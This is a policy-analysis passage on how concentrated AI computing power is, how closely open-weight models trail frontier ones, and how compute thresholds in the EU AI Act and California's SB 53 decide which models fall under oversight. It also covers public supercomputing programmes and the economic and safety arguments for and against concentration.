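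The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar lag. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, with Anthropic's Claude models. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it performed like Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. AISI's internal tests of earlier open-weight models had found a lag of 6 to 10 months, so open-weight models seem to be catching up in this area.

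Benchmark scores may overstate how good open models are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores, especially for users who keep bringing new kinds of problems. Open models have still become useful for paid work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

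Whether companies behind the frontier can keep up depends on their income. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight developers to be the first to run short of funding, perhaps as early as late 2026, and to release weaker models three to nine months later.

Leading the field costs far more than following it. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, it would spend that much in four days. New entrants near the frontier therefore tend to be companies that already have great resources, such as Microsoft, whose MAI-2 base model predicts OpenAI's test code better than GPT-4 did.

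### Laws that use a compute threshold

Lawmakers in Europe and California have used training compute to decide which models need the closest oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

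California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its strictest requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Reaching the 10^25 FLOP threshold takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which would cost $14 million at $2 an hour. Reaching California's threshold would cost $140 million at the same rate. These costs fall as chips improve, so more developers can cross a fixed threshold each year.

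When EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were among the very few models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30. It looked for models with undisclosed compute by searching public leaderboards for any that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to be above that threshold. This method works less well now, because Kimi K2.5 would easily qualify with little more than half the threshold compute.

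In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Based on past trends, Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These figures may understate how many models the law will cover, because older and smaller models are less likely to enter the database.

Nobody outside the companies can currently tell whether the projection is proving accurate. Epoch AI's May 2026 data include no compute estimates for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Regulators can ask developers for these figures, but others have little way to check which developers should be covered.

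Greater efficiency, by contrast, lets developers build more capable models without crossing a fixed threshold. Kimi K2.5 scores 22 ECI points above GPT-4, yet it falls below both thresholds. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate is right, GPT-5 falls below California's threshold and would not count as a frontier model under the state's law. The law would still cover OpenAI if it had trained another model above the threshold.

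Lawmakers who want to keep a threshold up to date therefore have to decide what it is for. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would cover only models within a factor of ten of the largest known run. To cover every model as capable as GPT-4, lawmakers would have had to lower the threshold to below 10^24 FLOP by early 2026, assuming algorithms became three times as efficient each year. No compute threshold covers every dangerous model. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

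### Public computing programmes

Governments have tried to widen access by offering researchers and small companies time on public machines. The US National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, shares government supercomputers along with chips and credits that companies contribute. The EU's AI Factories programme offers similar access to European supercomputers.

JUPITER, Europe's most powerful supercomputer, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips from the same generation as the H100, which together have less than 2% of the computing power of Colossus 2. In the United States, El Capitan has roughly 3% of Colossus 2's performance and is used mainly for nuclear weapons research.

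If JUPITER's operators gave the whole machine to one training run at 40% utilisation, that run could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 12 days and match GPT-4's training compute in less than four weeks. A run the size of Grok 4's would take 20 months. Public machines can therefore train models at the scale of the 2023 frontier, and even one like Kimi K2.5, but only if governments let one project displace hundreds of others.

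The European Commission also plans several "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. If each chip matched Google's seventh-generation TPU, which equals about 2.3 H100s, one gigafactory would have the computing power of about 230,000 H100s. That is about 15% of Colossus 2, and 6% of the 3.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects at Meta's Hyperion site by January 2028. With the gigafactories, European developers could realistically train strong models, though not the largest ones.

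### Whether concentration is a problem

The main economic objection is that a few companies could decide who gets to use advanced AI and at what price. OpenAI presented its compute as a competitive advantage in its memo to investors, saying that "compute is now a product constraint" and that its lead over Anthropic was widening. Pilz and colleagues expect that smaller companies may have to specialise in areas the leaders neglect.

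The cloud companies have power over the developers too. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud businesses of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times. Alphabet and Amazon also rent Anthropic much of its compute, and all three cloud companies develop models that compete with Anthropic's. They could gain from AI whichever developer succeeds, and a new developer would probably have to do business with at least one of them.

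The argument for concentration is that governments can supervise a few developers more easily than hundreds. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors in compute to encounter most dangerous capabilities first. Governments could require these developers to test for such capabilities and share the results, then use the time before others catch up to prepare defences. For example, a leading model might find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues think this oversight would address the most severe risks, at least for a time.

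In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so supervising the leading companies would not prevent such attacks. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading companies' models in cyber security, so defenders have at most a few months' warning.

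A short lag also weakens the case that concentration gives the leaders lasting market power, because customers can switch to a model that is nearly as good and often much cheaper. If the leaders pulled further ahead, supervising a few companies would be more effective, but those companies would also have more power over their customers. Governments that rely on concentration for safety would then need stronger competition rules.
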